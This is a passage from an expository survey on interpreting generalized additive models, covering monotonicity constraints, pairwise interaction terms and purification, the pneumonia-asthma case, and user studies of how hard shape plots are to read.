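Experts may not notice monotonicity violations when they see only individual predictions. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained pairs of XGBoost models to predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. In each pair, one model was constrained so that its prediction could never rise as features such as age and tumour stage increased. Six clinicians compared the two models on 36 patients each, using bar charts of the five features that mattered most for each patient. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time,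 showing no overall preference for it, but chose it more often for patients on whom the two models' explanations differed more. The charts came from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features, and a chart for one patient can't show that a curve changes direction. Shape plots would have made the violations much easier to see.

### When the expected direction hides a fault in the data

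Forcing a direction is most useful when a dip is just noise. Vallon and colleagues found that their constraints improved accuracy with 100 or 200 training patients and made no difference with more. Reversing the constraints lowered accuracy at every sample size. Pazzani and colleagues found the same pattern with their dementia rules, which were 90.7% accurate with the expected directions, 90.6% without constraints and 88.1% with the directions reversed. A clear drop in accuracy after adding a constraint is therefore a warning that the expected direction conflicts with the data.

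The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence, as the Taiwanese credit data show. The default rate there rises with the length of the latest payment delay up to three months, then falls between three and four. Chen and Ye suggest that lenders hand long-overdue accounts to aggressive debt collectors, or that people with bad records rarely get credit and so are missing from the sample. Both explanations are plausible, but the dataset has no information to test them. The unconstrained model's curve turned down after two months, while the constrained curve stayed almost flat from there. Chen and Ye consider the flat curve wrong too, since a longer delay should mean a higher risk.

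The constraint hid the problem without correcting it. The AUC did not reveal it either, partly because only 65 of the 30,000 customers were more than four months late. The test data also came from the same source as the training data, so they would contain the same distortion. Chen and Ye knew about the problem because they had plotted the raw default rates and the unconstrained curves. An analyst who received only the monotone model would see a curve that levels off, and might conclude that a four-month delay is no worse than a two-month delay.

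In a well-known pneumonia model, asthma seemed to lower the risk of death. If the developers had required asthma to raise the risk from the start, they would have had no odd result to investigate. An analyst can avoid missing such a result by first training the model without constraints, then investigating any effect in an unexpected direction before deciding whether to remove it.

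## Pairwise interactions: when one curve per feature is not the whole model

On working days in Washington, people hire the most bicycles around 8 am and 5 pm, but on days off hires rise to a single broad peak around midday. A GAM with one curve for the hour averages the two patterns, so it is wrong on both kinds of day. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed keeping the curves and adding a few terms that each depend on two features. They called the result a GA2M.

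Adding pairwise interactions improves accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that an EBM's typical error is about 100 bicycles an hour without pairs and about 55 with them. On the Adult census data, pairs raise accuracy only from 87.0% to 87.1%.

Whether two features interact can also depend on the link function. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example y = x₁x₂. The effect of x₁ on y depends on x₂, but log y = log x₁ + log x₂ has no interaction. A GAM with a log link can therefore fit this relationship exactly without pairwise terms.

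### Reading a heat map

A heat map has one feature along each axis, and the colour at each point shows the pair's contribution to the score. In an EBM, the map is a grid of rectangles, each with a single value that the model adds to the heights of the curves.

Questions about a single feature become much harder to answer. In the bicycle model, one curve and seven heat maps involve the hour. With a plain GAM, the effect of moving from 8 am to 10 am is the difference between two heights on the hour curve. With the GA2M, a reader has to add eight differences, seven of which depend on other features, so no single plot shows the total effect of a change in hour. When *Interpretability-by-Design* computed the total for every row of the data, the move from 8 am to 10 am lowered the prediction by 257 to 430 bicycles for the middle 90% of working-day rows. On days off it raised the prediction by 54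 to 215. The prediction fell every hour from 6 pm to 11 pm on 97% of working days, but on only 78% of days off.

*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) recovers one plot per feature by adding up all the terms that contain the feature and drawing the lowest and highest total at each value, which gives a band instead of a curve. A wide band shows that other features matter, but not which ones.

### One model, three contradictory sets of plots

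Centring fixes the height of each curve, but it doesn't settle how much of a feature's effect belongs in its curve and how much in its heat maps. Suppose a model scores the risk of a side effect for patients who may take drug A, drug B, both or neither, with a quarter of the patients in each group. The score is 4 for patients who take both drugs and 0 for everyone else. All three of these sets of plots give exactly those scores:

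| Plots | Constant | Curve for A (without, with) | Curve for B (without, with) | Heat map: neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless alone | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful alone | 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Purified | 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A reader who looks only at the curves will conclude that neither drug matters if shown the "harmless alone" plots, and that each is dangerous if shown the "harmful alone" plots. Both sets of plots represent the model exactly, because values can be shifted between the curves (which statisticians call main effects) and the heat map as long as the sums stay the same.

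This happens with real data too. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model of Californian house prices whose heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The problem disappeared when they moved the effects of latitude alone and longitude alone out of the map.

### Purification

Their method, purification, puts as much as possible into the curves. They define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can describe. In a pure heat map, every row and every column averages to zero, with each rectangle weighted by its share of the population. The algorithm works as follows:

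1. Subtract each row's average from that row, and add it to the row feature's curve.
2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat until all the averages are zero, then centre the curves and move their averages into the constant.

In the "harmless alone" heat map, patients without A have the values 0 and 0, and those with A have 0 and 4, so the row averages are 0 and 2. Subtracting each row's average leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −2 and 2 in the second, and raises A's curve by 2 for patients who take A. The column averages are now −1 and +1. Subtracting those leaves the checkerboard in the table. One pass is enough here because the groups are equal in size. With other weights the algorithm may need several passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly.

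The result depends on the population. If only a quarter of patients took each drug, independently of the other, the purified curves would be −0.25 and +0.75, and A's curve would rise by 1 instead of 2. Each patient's prediction would stay the same. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that analysts have to specify the population before interpreting any effect. They also found that purification mattered less for GA2Ms trained as EBMs are, with the curves fitted before the pairs. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the age curve barely changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement that takes part in many interactions, changed significantly.

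Purified plots are not always the easiest to read. The purified curve for A rises by 2, which is correct as an average over patients with and without B. But A has no effect on patients who don't take B, and the "harmless alone" plots make this obvious. In the purified plots, a reader has to notice that the curve's rise of 2 cancels a fall of 2 in the heat map. Purification does offer a fixed convention, so two analysts who start from the same model and population will get the same plots.

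SHAP, the post-hoc method behind the bar charts in the prostate cancer study, goes further and gives each feature a single number. Enouen and Liu (2025) explain in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP divides each interaction equally among its features. For a patient who takes only A, A's contribution is therefore 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and B's is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Stopping A would leave the score at 0, even though the +0.5 looks like a reason to stop.

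Purification also does not make plots stable when the model is retrained. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained several models ten times each on random samples of the Californian data. They measured how much each curve varied relative to its size, where 0 means that all ten curves were identical. The latitude curve of a neural additive model with pairs scored 0.067 even after purification, compared with 0.006 for their own network, whose terms satisfy the zero-average condition throughout training. They attribute the remaining instability to the neural networks themselves.

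### GAMI-Net's three constraints

GAMI-Net tries to separate curves from heat maps during training. Yang and colleagues impose three constraints:

- **Sparsity.** The program ranks the curves by how much they vary over the data, and keeps the smallest number that brings the validation error within 1% of the lowest value reached. It then does the same for the pairs.
- **Heredity.** A pair may enter only if the model has kept a curve for at least one of its two features. (Strong heredity, a stricter version that GAMI-Net doesn't use, requires both curves.)
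- **Marginal clarity.** Training penalises the overlap between each curve and the heat maps that contain its feature:

|average over the data of fⱼ(xⱼ) × fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)|

After centring, the "harmful alone" plots have a penalty of 2 for each drug, and the purified plots have a penalty of zero. But plots can have a penalty of zero without being purified. Suppose the constant is 1, A's curve is −1 without the drug and +1 with it, and B has no curve. The heat map gives 0 to patients without A, −2 to those who take only A and +2 to those who take both. The scores are again 0, 0, 0 and 4. Heredity holds because A has a curve, and the penalty is zero, but B's average effect is entirely in the heat map. Training the curves first makes this unlikely, since B would normally get a curve at that stage. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) notes that sparsity and heredity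 are hard constraints, while marginal clarity is a soft one.

Heredity can exclude a real interaction. If each drug were harmful alone but the two were harmless together, both curves would be flat, and GAMI-Net could drop them and then exclude the pair. Yang and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from heredity in their tests, so such cases may be rare.

Purifying a model can also make it less sparse. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the formula behind the data had two single-feature terms and two joint terms. Purifying that formula gives six curves and two heat maps. GAMI-Net recovered all eight terms from 100 candidate features, whereas the EBM kept 100 curves and 20 heat maps. GAMI-Net was much less sparse on the bicycle data, where it kept 9 of the 12 curves and all 20 permitted heat maps.

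### BAM: simpler heat maps

None of these constraints limits how complicated a heat map may look. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, published in November, complains that the maps from EBMs and NODE-GAM (a GA2M that combines trees with neural-network training) have such irregular contours that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. BAM stands for bivariate additive model. It has no separate curves, only a sum of two-feature components, each shaped like a single hill or a single dip:

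f(z) = a × exp(−½ d²)

Here z is the pair of feature values, a is the height (negative for a dip), and d is the distance from the centre, scaled by the component's width in that direction. The contours are roughly elliptical and may be tilted, and the slopes may be steeper on one side than the other. Eight numbers describe the shape. Training also chooses the features, and if it picks the same one twice, the component becomes an ordinary curve.

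Koike's example predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from three components. A hill raises the score of women in first class, a dip lowers that of older passengers in third class, and another hill raises that of women without siblings or spouses on board. For one passenger, the components contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a score of about −1.92, which corresponds to a survival probability of 13%. Koike checks the first two components against historical accounts, which would be hard with a jagged map.

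With 15 components, the results on six datasets were:

| Dataset and measure | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, error | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle hire, error | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality, error | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic, AUC | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Adult income, AUC | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes, AUC | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

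Koike calls BAM's accuracy comparable to that of standard GAMs. This is fair on average, but BAM is far better on the bicycle data and slightly worse on four of the other datasets. The Titanic differences are well within the variation between test folds.

Koike did not test BAM with readers, so the claim that people can audit it rests on how the plots look. Each component is easier to describe than an irregular map, but sex and class each appear in two of the three Titanic components, so a reader has to combine two plots to find the effect of either. The hills and dips are also not pure interactions, because their rows and columns don't average to zero. Koike leaves open whether different sets of components could describe the same model.

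### CALM: conditional curves

*Interpretability-by-Design*, first released in February 2026, replaces the heat maps with more curves. Its model, CALM, gives each feature one plot with up to four curves by default, each labelled with the condition under which it applies. For example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve is at +246 bicycles and the day-off curve is at −122.

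To find the conditions, the program trains a black box and looks for features whose effect on the black box's predictions varies from case to case. For each such feature, it grows a small decision tree that splits the data into regions where the effect is more uniform, then keeps the trees that help most to reproduce the black box. It then fits the curves to the original data, and the final predictions are made without the black box.

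A change in one feature can also switch the curve that applies to another. Temperature matters during the day but barely at night, so its plot has one curve for hours up to 6 am and another for later hours. Moving from 6 am to 7 am therefore changes the hour's own contribution and switches the temperature curve, but the hour's curve shows only the first effect. A dotted line at 6.5 with an upward arrow marks the switch. Crossing that line raises the prediction by 36 to 334 bicycles more than the hour's curve shows, depending on the other features.

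On 24 datasets, CALM was never clearly less accurate than an EBM without pairs. Compared with an EBM with pairs, it was better on one dataset, level on 12 and worse on 11. CALM added about eight curves to the plain GAM on average, while the EBM with pairs added about 15 heat maps. CALM is weaker when one feature's effect changes gradually with another feature, because a few separate curves can only approximate that change, while a heat map can represent it.

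Unlike Koike, CALM's developers tested their plots on people. They recruited 25 participants online, 13 of whom rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. Participants read instructions for CALM plots and answered five practice questions on an artificial CALM model, getting 83% right. They then answered two multiple-choice questions about the hour in the bicycle model, once with CALM's curves and once with a GA2M's curve and heat maps:

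| Question | CALM correct | GA2M correct |
|---|---|---|
| How long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 bicycles | 40% | 12% |
| The other question about a change in the hour | 68% | 56% |
| Both questions together | 54% | 34% |

The developers report that the overall difference, 27 correct answers out of 50 against 17, is statistically significant. Seven of the ten extra correct answers came from the first question. The developers acknowledge that they did not vary the order of presentation or balance the difficulty of the datasets. Participants saw CALM first, after a warm-up, and had no warm-up for the GA2M. This probably favoured CALM, although having already answered questions about bicycles may have helped participants with the GA2M.

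The low score for the heat maps is harder to attribute to inexperience because even the 13 advanced participants got only 31% of the questions right with them, compared with 65% with CALM. But participants overall still missed nearly half the questions with CALM, and the study did not include a plain GAM for comparison.

### Whether a GA2M deserves the same label

Sudjianto and Zhang give plain GAMs and GAMI-Net the same overall rating. Enouen and Liu describe the usual justification for counting two-feature terms as interpretable: people can still view them as heat maps, though this only shows that each term can be drawn. People called the plain GAM interpretable largely because one curve shows a feature's whole effect on the score. In a GA2M, this is true only for features that belong to no pair.

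A single label for the whole family therefore leaves out too much. In a GA2M with ten features and one pair, eight features are as easy to read as in a plain GAM. In the bicycle model, a reader needs eight plots to see the effect of the hour. A developer who calls a GA2M interpretable should at least report how many heat maps each feature appears in.

When a feature interacts only with one yes-or-no feature, the developer can also improve the display by replacing the heat map with two curves, one for "yes" and one for "no". The heat map has two rows, and adding each row to the feature's original curve gives these curves exactly, without training a new model. Differences along them do not depend on how the content was divided between the single-feature curves and the heat map, so in all three sets of plots for the drugs, taking A adds 0 for patients without B and 4 for patients with B. The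 method soon becomes impractical as the number of pairs grows. Even if all seven of the hour's partners were yes-or-no features, showing the hour's effect would take 128 curves.

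## Inspecting the plots to test a claim of transparency

Although a developer can count a model's heat maps without looking at them, people who want to show that an additive model is transparent usually print its plots and discuss them. This practice became widely known through a model of pneumonia deaths in which asthma appeared to protect patients.

### Asthma in the pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat as outpatients. Neural networks predicted deaths best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which learned if-then rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because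 hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma by removing that feature and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe to send home. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but had a single weight for it that they could change.

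Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had one term for each of 46 features and 10 terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest (a black box that averages many decision trees). The asthma plot again showed a lower risk. So did the plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet investigated. In the slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list.

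The plot for heart rate had a different problem because the dataset had no recorded rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute. It gave a rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The plot showed high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates and roughly constant risk from 40 to 120, so a reader might conclude, without evidence, that differences within the normal range don't matter.

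These discoveries are good evidence that inspection can expose serious faults, including some that nobody was looking for. They don't show how often inspection succeeds, because nobody knows how many faults the same people overlooked.

### Deleting or redrawing a curve

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma term. An analyst can delete it, or an expert can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose that a patient's other terms and the constant add up to −2.1, and that asthma contributes −0.3 (both numbers are invented):

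| Asthma term | Score | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| As trained, −0.3 | −2.4 | 8% |
| Deleted | −2.1 | 11% |
| Redrawn as +0.3 | −1.8 | 14% |

The data cannot show how high the redrawn value should be, since they presumably include few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. The +0.3 would therefore be an expert's judgement. Deleting the term avoids that judgement, but it treats asthma as irrelevant, which Caruana and colleagues consider false for patients who stay at home. Even after the deletion, if wheezing or chronic lung disease carries some of the same effect, patients with asthma will still get predictions that are too low. Retraining without the asthma feature could make this worse, because the related features would take over more of its effect.

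Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is for. In his slides, Caruana calls the original model correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. He also shows an edit that makes the age curve monotone, removing a drop above age 100. The 2015 paper had attributed this drop to mild overfitting, since very few patients were that old.

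After an edit, the plot still shows exactly what the model computes, because the program uses the edited values. But it no longer shows the values that training produced. Unless the developers keep a list of their edits, someone who later sees asthma raising the risk by 0.3 could easily mistake an expert's opinion for a result from 9,847 patients.

### The argument behind the practice

Zhong and colleagues state the usual reasoning briefly: each shape function depends on one feature, so people can plot it, and GAMs are interpretable because people can easily visualise the entire model. Rudin and colleagues likewise call the standard form of a GAM interpretable because it only adds up functions of single features. To get from there to a claim that a particular model is transparent takes four premises:

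1. The plotted terms are the model's own.
2. The plots show all of the model.
3. A reader can read the plots and combine them.
4. What the reader learns is what the claim of transparency promised.

Only experiments can establish whether people can read and combine the plots. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) examines how difficult people find this. How much a reader can conclude from one set of plots is also uncertain, because *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that GAMs of similar accuracy can look very different. Zhang and colleagues also warn that dependencies between the curves obscure each feature's effect. A developer can test the first two premises on the model itself because they don't involve readers.

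To test whether the plots show the model's own terms, the developer looks up every term's plotted value for some cases, adds the values to the constant and compares each total with the program's score. This is the calculation that gave 550 for Fiji in the toy model. A GAM passes because its score is defined as this sum. Partial dependence plots of a black box would generally fail, and so would the average slopes that HingeEBM prints in place of its bent lines. The pneumonia plots pass even though each line is the average of 100 models trained on random resamples of the patients, because averaging the scores of additive models gives another additive model. The error bars on those plots show how much the 100 models varied and are not used in the prediction.

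### Plots that readers never see

Readers can use the same sum to check whether the plots are complete, because leaving out a term makes the total wrong. A full set of plots always exists for a GAM or GA2M, but readers often see only some of them. Caruana and colleagues printed 28 of the pneumonia model's 56 terms for lack of space. They would prefer to show every term when a model has fewer than 100.

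Their second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456 terms, too many to go through them all. Instead, they picked three patients and displayed the six terms that raised each patient's risk most. For the second patient, these were all drugs, several of them for chemotherapy, which suggested a cancer that was not responding to treatment.

The published numbers make it possible to work out how much these plots leave out. Caruana and colleagues explain that a model with no terms would predict the base rate, which is 8.91% here, or a score of −2.32. The difference between this and a patient's score is the total contribution of all the terms:

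| Patient | Predicted probability | All terms | The six terms shown | The 4,450 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | +4.95 | +1.49 | +3.46 |
| 2 | 0.926 | +4.86 | +1.54 | +3.32 |
| 3 | 0.087 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.22 |

For the two high-risk patients, about two thirds of the increase comes from terms that were not shown. For the third patient, all six plots indicate a higher risk, but the prediction is slightly below the base rate, so a doctor who saw only those plots would get the direction wrong.

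Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, and say that the number relevant to any one patient is often below 100. Still, they conclude that people can fully "understand" the model's predictions, both for single patients and overall. The table doesn't support this. The complete set of plots would be exact, but nobody will look at plots for thousands of terms. A selection needs to be shown with at least the total contribution of the terms left out.

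### Five additive models on the same data

Zschech and colleagues inspected models' output as part of a comparison between methods. They trained five additive models and six others (linear or logistic regression, decision trees and four black boxes) on twelve datasets, seven with yes-or-no outcomes and five with numerical ones, mostly using default settings. For interpretability, they used two of Lipton's criteria. They inspected each additive model's entire output to judge simulatability and single curves to judge decomposability, using the Adult census data as their example.

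They found the plots from the spline model, the EBM and GAMI-Net easy to understand. In the spline model, age begins to raise the chance of a high income at about 30. The effect grows until 50, declines slightly until 70 and then rises again until 80. The other two models had similar age curves, but the three differed on capital gains. In the EBM, several features were almost equally important, while GAMI-Net relied mostly on one, which may have absorbed part of the others' effects.

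The neural additive model's plots were too jagged to read, and the model was also inaccurate. Zschech and colleagues blame the default settings, so this was a failure of one fitted model, not of neural additive models in general.

The fifth model, ExNN, is hard to read because of its structure. It is an additive index model, which means that each curve takes a weighted mixture of all the features as its input:

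score = β₀ + h₁(a₁x₁ + … + aₚxₚ) + h₂(b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ) + …

Suppose that one of these curves has "half of age plus half of weekly hours" on its horizontal axis. It peaks at 45 with a height of 0 and falls by 0.1 for every unit on either side. The effect of being 50 instead of 30 is then:

| Weekly hours | Position and height at 30 | Position and height at 50 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35, height −1.0 | 45, height 0 | +1.0 |
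| 60 | 45, height 0 | 55, height −1.0 | −1.0 |

The curve is smooth and simple, but a reader can't tell from it whether age raises or lowers the score. In a real ExNN, every mixture can contain every feature. ExNN's plots and weights come from the model itself and together show all of it, so ExNN satisfies the first two premises. Zschech and colleagues describe its logic as "transparent but difficult to comprehend", and they found its plots hardly interpretable when many features were involved.

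This is a summary of their comparison of the five models, with the results for the Adult data added. F1 is an accuracy score, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Curves | Complexity | What users can control | F1 | Training time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splines | Smooth | Low | Sparsity, smoothing | 0.854 | 39 seconds |
| EBM | Steps with sharp jumps | Increased, as it lacks sparsity | Number of interactions | 0.866 | 22 seconds |
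| Neural additive model | Jagged | Low | Regularization | 0.727 | 26 minutes |
| GAMI-Net | Smooth | Low | Sparsity, smoothness, interactions | 0.856 | 9 minutes |
| ExNN | Smooth, but of mixtures | High | Sparsity, smoothness | 0.851 | 44 seconds |

The neural additive model's low complexity evidently refers to its structure, since its plots were the least readable of all.

Zschech and colleagues drew four design principles from the comparison. Developers should constrain the curves so that they remain comprehensible but can still follow complex patterns. (The single hills and dips in Koike's BAM are a later attempt at this.) They should also keep the model to a manageable size and let users adjust its structure, such as its sparsity or smoothness. Finally, models should be quick and simple to train. This matters for transparency because people who find a fault in a plot are less likely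 to change the model and look again if every attempt takes half an hour and careful tuning.

### How the visual check affects the accuracy results

Zschech and colleagues mainly conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They support this by noting that interpretable models were best, or tied for best, on five of the twelve datasets. On one of the five, which covers a bank's marketing calls, ExNN tied with two black boxes at an F1 of 0.899. But Zschech and colleagues could hardly interpret ExNN's plots. If ExNN is excluded, the best interpretable model on that dataset is the EBM, with 0.895, and interpretable models are best or tied for best on four datasets instead of five.

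ExNN also narrows the gap on data about airline passengers, where it scored 0.951 against 0.963 for XGBoost. A decision tree scored 0.950, but it could grow to a depth of 12, which allows 4,096 leaves. The EBM scored 0.945. These gaps are small, so the conclusion largely holds for the yes-or-no outcomes. It is weaker for the bicycle data, where the EBM's error was 0.060, nearly 50% higher than XGBoost's 0.041, although Zschech and colleagues describe all the differences as marginal.

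More seriously, they discussed plots only for the Adult data. One of the EBM's wins came on crime statistics with 99 features. That model has up to 109 plots, including the ten interactions they allowed, and the paper shows none of them. Linear regression did almost as well on the same data, with an error of 0.312 against the EBM's 0.311. To show that a model can be both accurate and readable, researchers have to measure the accuracy and inspect the plots of the same fitted model.

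### The developers' eye as the test

Zschech and colleagues judged the plots themselves. They say they wanted to assess whether a model produces "objectively comprehensible outputs", and they left users' perceptions for later field experiments. But "easily understood" is a claim about people, and the only people who judged the plots were five specialists. They also did not report working out any predictions from the plots, although simulatability requires this. Their negative verdicts are more convincing than their positive ones, because if specialists can't make sense of a plot, less experienced readers are unlikely to do better.

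The same five researchers and a sixth later ran a larger comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven GAMs and seven commonly used models on twenty datasets. They replaced the default settings with an extensive search totaling 68,500 model runs, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier study. They again examined the visual output qualitatively and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. However, they introduce the new GAMs as "fully interpretable", which is a strange starting point for a study meant to assess how interpretable they are.

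### Labels for whole families of models

Nobody can look at the plots from 68,500 runs, so large comparisons tend to label types of model instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark from January 2026, covers 216 datasets and gives each type one of Lipton's three labels before training anything:

| Label | Types of model |
|---|---|
| Simulatable | Decision trees, symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) |
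| Decomposable | Linear and polynomial regression, EBMs, additive neural networks |
| Algorithmically transparent | Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) |

The benchmark limits model size for some of these labels. For example, its trees can have at most six levels of questions. But it sets no limit on the number of curves in an EBM, so an EBM with five curves and one with 500 would both count as decomposable. The label also covers polynomial regression of degree three. With ten features, such a model can have 285 terms before any penalty removes some. Each feature appears in 66 of them, so the effect of one feature is hardly separate from the effects of the others.

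*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* acknowledges that it does not try to measure interpretability, because there is no accepted, objective metric. Its labels are a reasonable way to choose which methods to compare, but they shouldn't be cited as evidence that a particular model is readable.

Judging a model by its family can also give a different answer from inspecting it. The benchmark reports that Kruschel and colleagues' criteria ranked decision trees low on interpretability, and it calls this counter-intuitive. A low rank would be odd for a tree with three questions but sensible for one with thousands of leaves, so a reader has to look at the fitted tree to tell whether the rank is reasonable.

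### Counting the cases behind each change

More recent practice tries to make inspection depend less on the inspector's visual judgment. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences by fitting several kinds of interpretable model, including GAMs. The tool reduces each model to its ten most important features and then refits it. The reader therefore sees every feature that contributes to the predictions, which would not be the case if the tool displayed only the top ten features of a larger model.

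The tool draws a histogram of the training sequences beneath each curve. Saveliev and colleagues advise users to find where a curve changes and check how many sequences support the change. This check would have exposed the gap in the pneumonia heart rates immediately. Caruana and colleagues also wanted histograms beside their plots when they were used in practice, along with the normal range of each measurement.

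A rough calculation shows how many cases a change needs. If n patients have a probability p of dying, chance alone typically shifts their observed log-odds by about

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With the pneumonia death rate of 11%, the error is 0.45 for 50 patients and 0.10 for 1,000. For a step between two groups of 1,000, the two errors combine to about 0.14. The pneumonia model's age curve rises by 0.15 between 82 and 86, which could easily be noise even with 1,000 patients on each side. The error would be somewhat smaller for very old patients because more of them die. The formula ignores the other features and doesn't replace a proper test, but it is a quick way to see which details of a curve aren't worth explaining.

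SeqMaestro adds three checks on each feature. It repeats the selection on 100 random halves of the data and counts how often the feature is chosen, tests whether the feature alone is related to the outcome in data held out from training, and removes the feature to see whether the model gets worse. The last check can mislead when two features carry the same information, because removing either one barely affects the model's performance.

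These checks matter because a small, readable model can be worthless. In one task, the models had to identify which stretches of mouse DNA regain a gene-silencing mark first. Models limited to the letters at fixed positions reached an AUC of 0.64, and none of their features was stable across the random halves. The density of one two-letter pattern passed all three checks and reached 0.84 on its own. Saveliev and colleagues also point out that a procedure designed to return ten features will return ten even when the outcomes are randomly shuffled. The resulting model would have ten exact plots, and a reader could probably think of a biological explanation for some of them.

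### A procedure for inspecting a model

These cases suggest the following order of work for anyone who wants to test a claim that an additive model is transparent:

1. Write down what the model is for and what readers should be able to do with its plots. An insurer and a doctor would reach different verdicts on the same asthma term.
2. List every term, the constant and the link function. Count the curves and heat maps, and note how many terms each feature appears in.
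3. Recalculate a few hundred predictions from the plotted values, including cases with missing or extreme measurements. If a difference is too large to be rounding, either a term is missing or the plots come from a separate method.
4. If there are too many plots to show, give the total contribution of the omitted terms for each case, or fit a smaller model and inspect that one instead.
5. Before opening the plots, ask someone who knows the subject to write down the direction they expect for each feature. Almost any curve looks plausible once somebody has thought of a reason for it.
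6. Go through each curve with a histogram beneath it. Mark every jump and change of direction, count the cases on both sides, and look for stretches without data and for codes such as 0 for "not measured".
7. Retrain the model on random halves of the data and check whether the marked changes recur.
8. Trace the remaining surprises back to how the data arose. The explanation for the asthma effect lay in hospital admissions, and no further analysis of the curve would have revealed it.
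9. Keep the original version of any curve you edit, with the reason for the change. Then measure the accuracy again, but don't undo the edit just because accuracy falls. The test data contain the same pattern as the training data, so removing a harmful pattern can make the model look worse.
10. Give the plots to people who did not build the model, and ask them to work out some predictions and the effects of some changes.

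## How hard the plots are to read, and who reads them correctly

Several teams have shown plots of additive models to people who had not helped build them. Some asked how much effort a plot took to read. Others checked whether people's answers were correct, or planted faults in the data to see who would notice. The results depend heavily on the task each team used to measure understanding.

### Predicting effort from the number of kinks

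*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* describes an attempt to predict from a curve's shape how hard people will find it to read. The researchers fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 real datasets, which gave them 1,120 plots, and picked 144 with a wide range of shapes. They standardised the axes and removed the feature names. They recruited 83 people online and excluded the 26 who missed any of the five questions on a test of reading line graphs.

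The other 57 practised reading values from plots, then rated the mental effort that plots required on a scale from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). At least 12 people rated each plot. A program also calculated five measures of each curve's complexity, and the researchers checked how much of the variance in the average ratings each measure explained:

| Measure | What the program calculates | Variance explained | Using the measure's logarithm |
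|---|---|---|---|
| Graph length | Length of the line from end to end | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| Polynomial degree | Lowest degree of polynomial that fits the curve closely | 57.5% | 73.5% |
| Visual chunks | Stretches between changes of direction | 69.1% | 85.7% |
| Kinks | Local maxima and minima | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| Kink distance | How closely the kinks crowd together | 48.4% | 69.5% |

Taking logarithms helped because each additional kink adds less effort than the one before. The researchers propose this formula:

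effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

They apply it to three plots of the same feature, each from a different kind of GAM:

| Kinks | Calculation | Predicted effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.724 + 1.377 × ln 5 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 1.724 + 1.377 × ln 7 | 4.40 |
| 50 | 1.724 + 1.377 × ln 51 | 7.14 |

They consider the first two plots similar enough that a developer should choose between them on accuracy, but think the third may be too complex to work with. The predicted effort rises by 0.56 when a plot goes from one kink to two, but by only 0.11 from 11 to 12.

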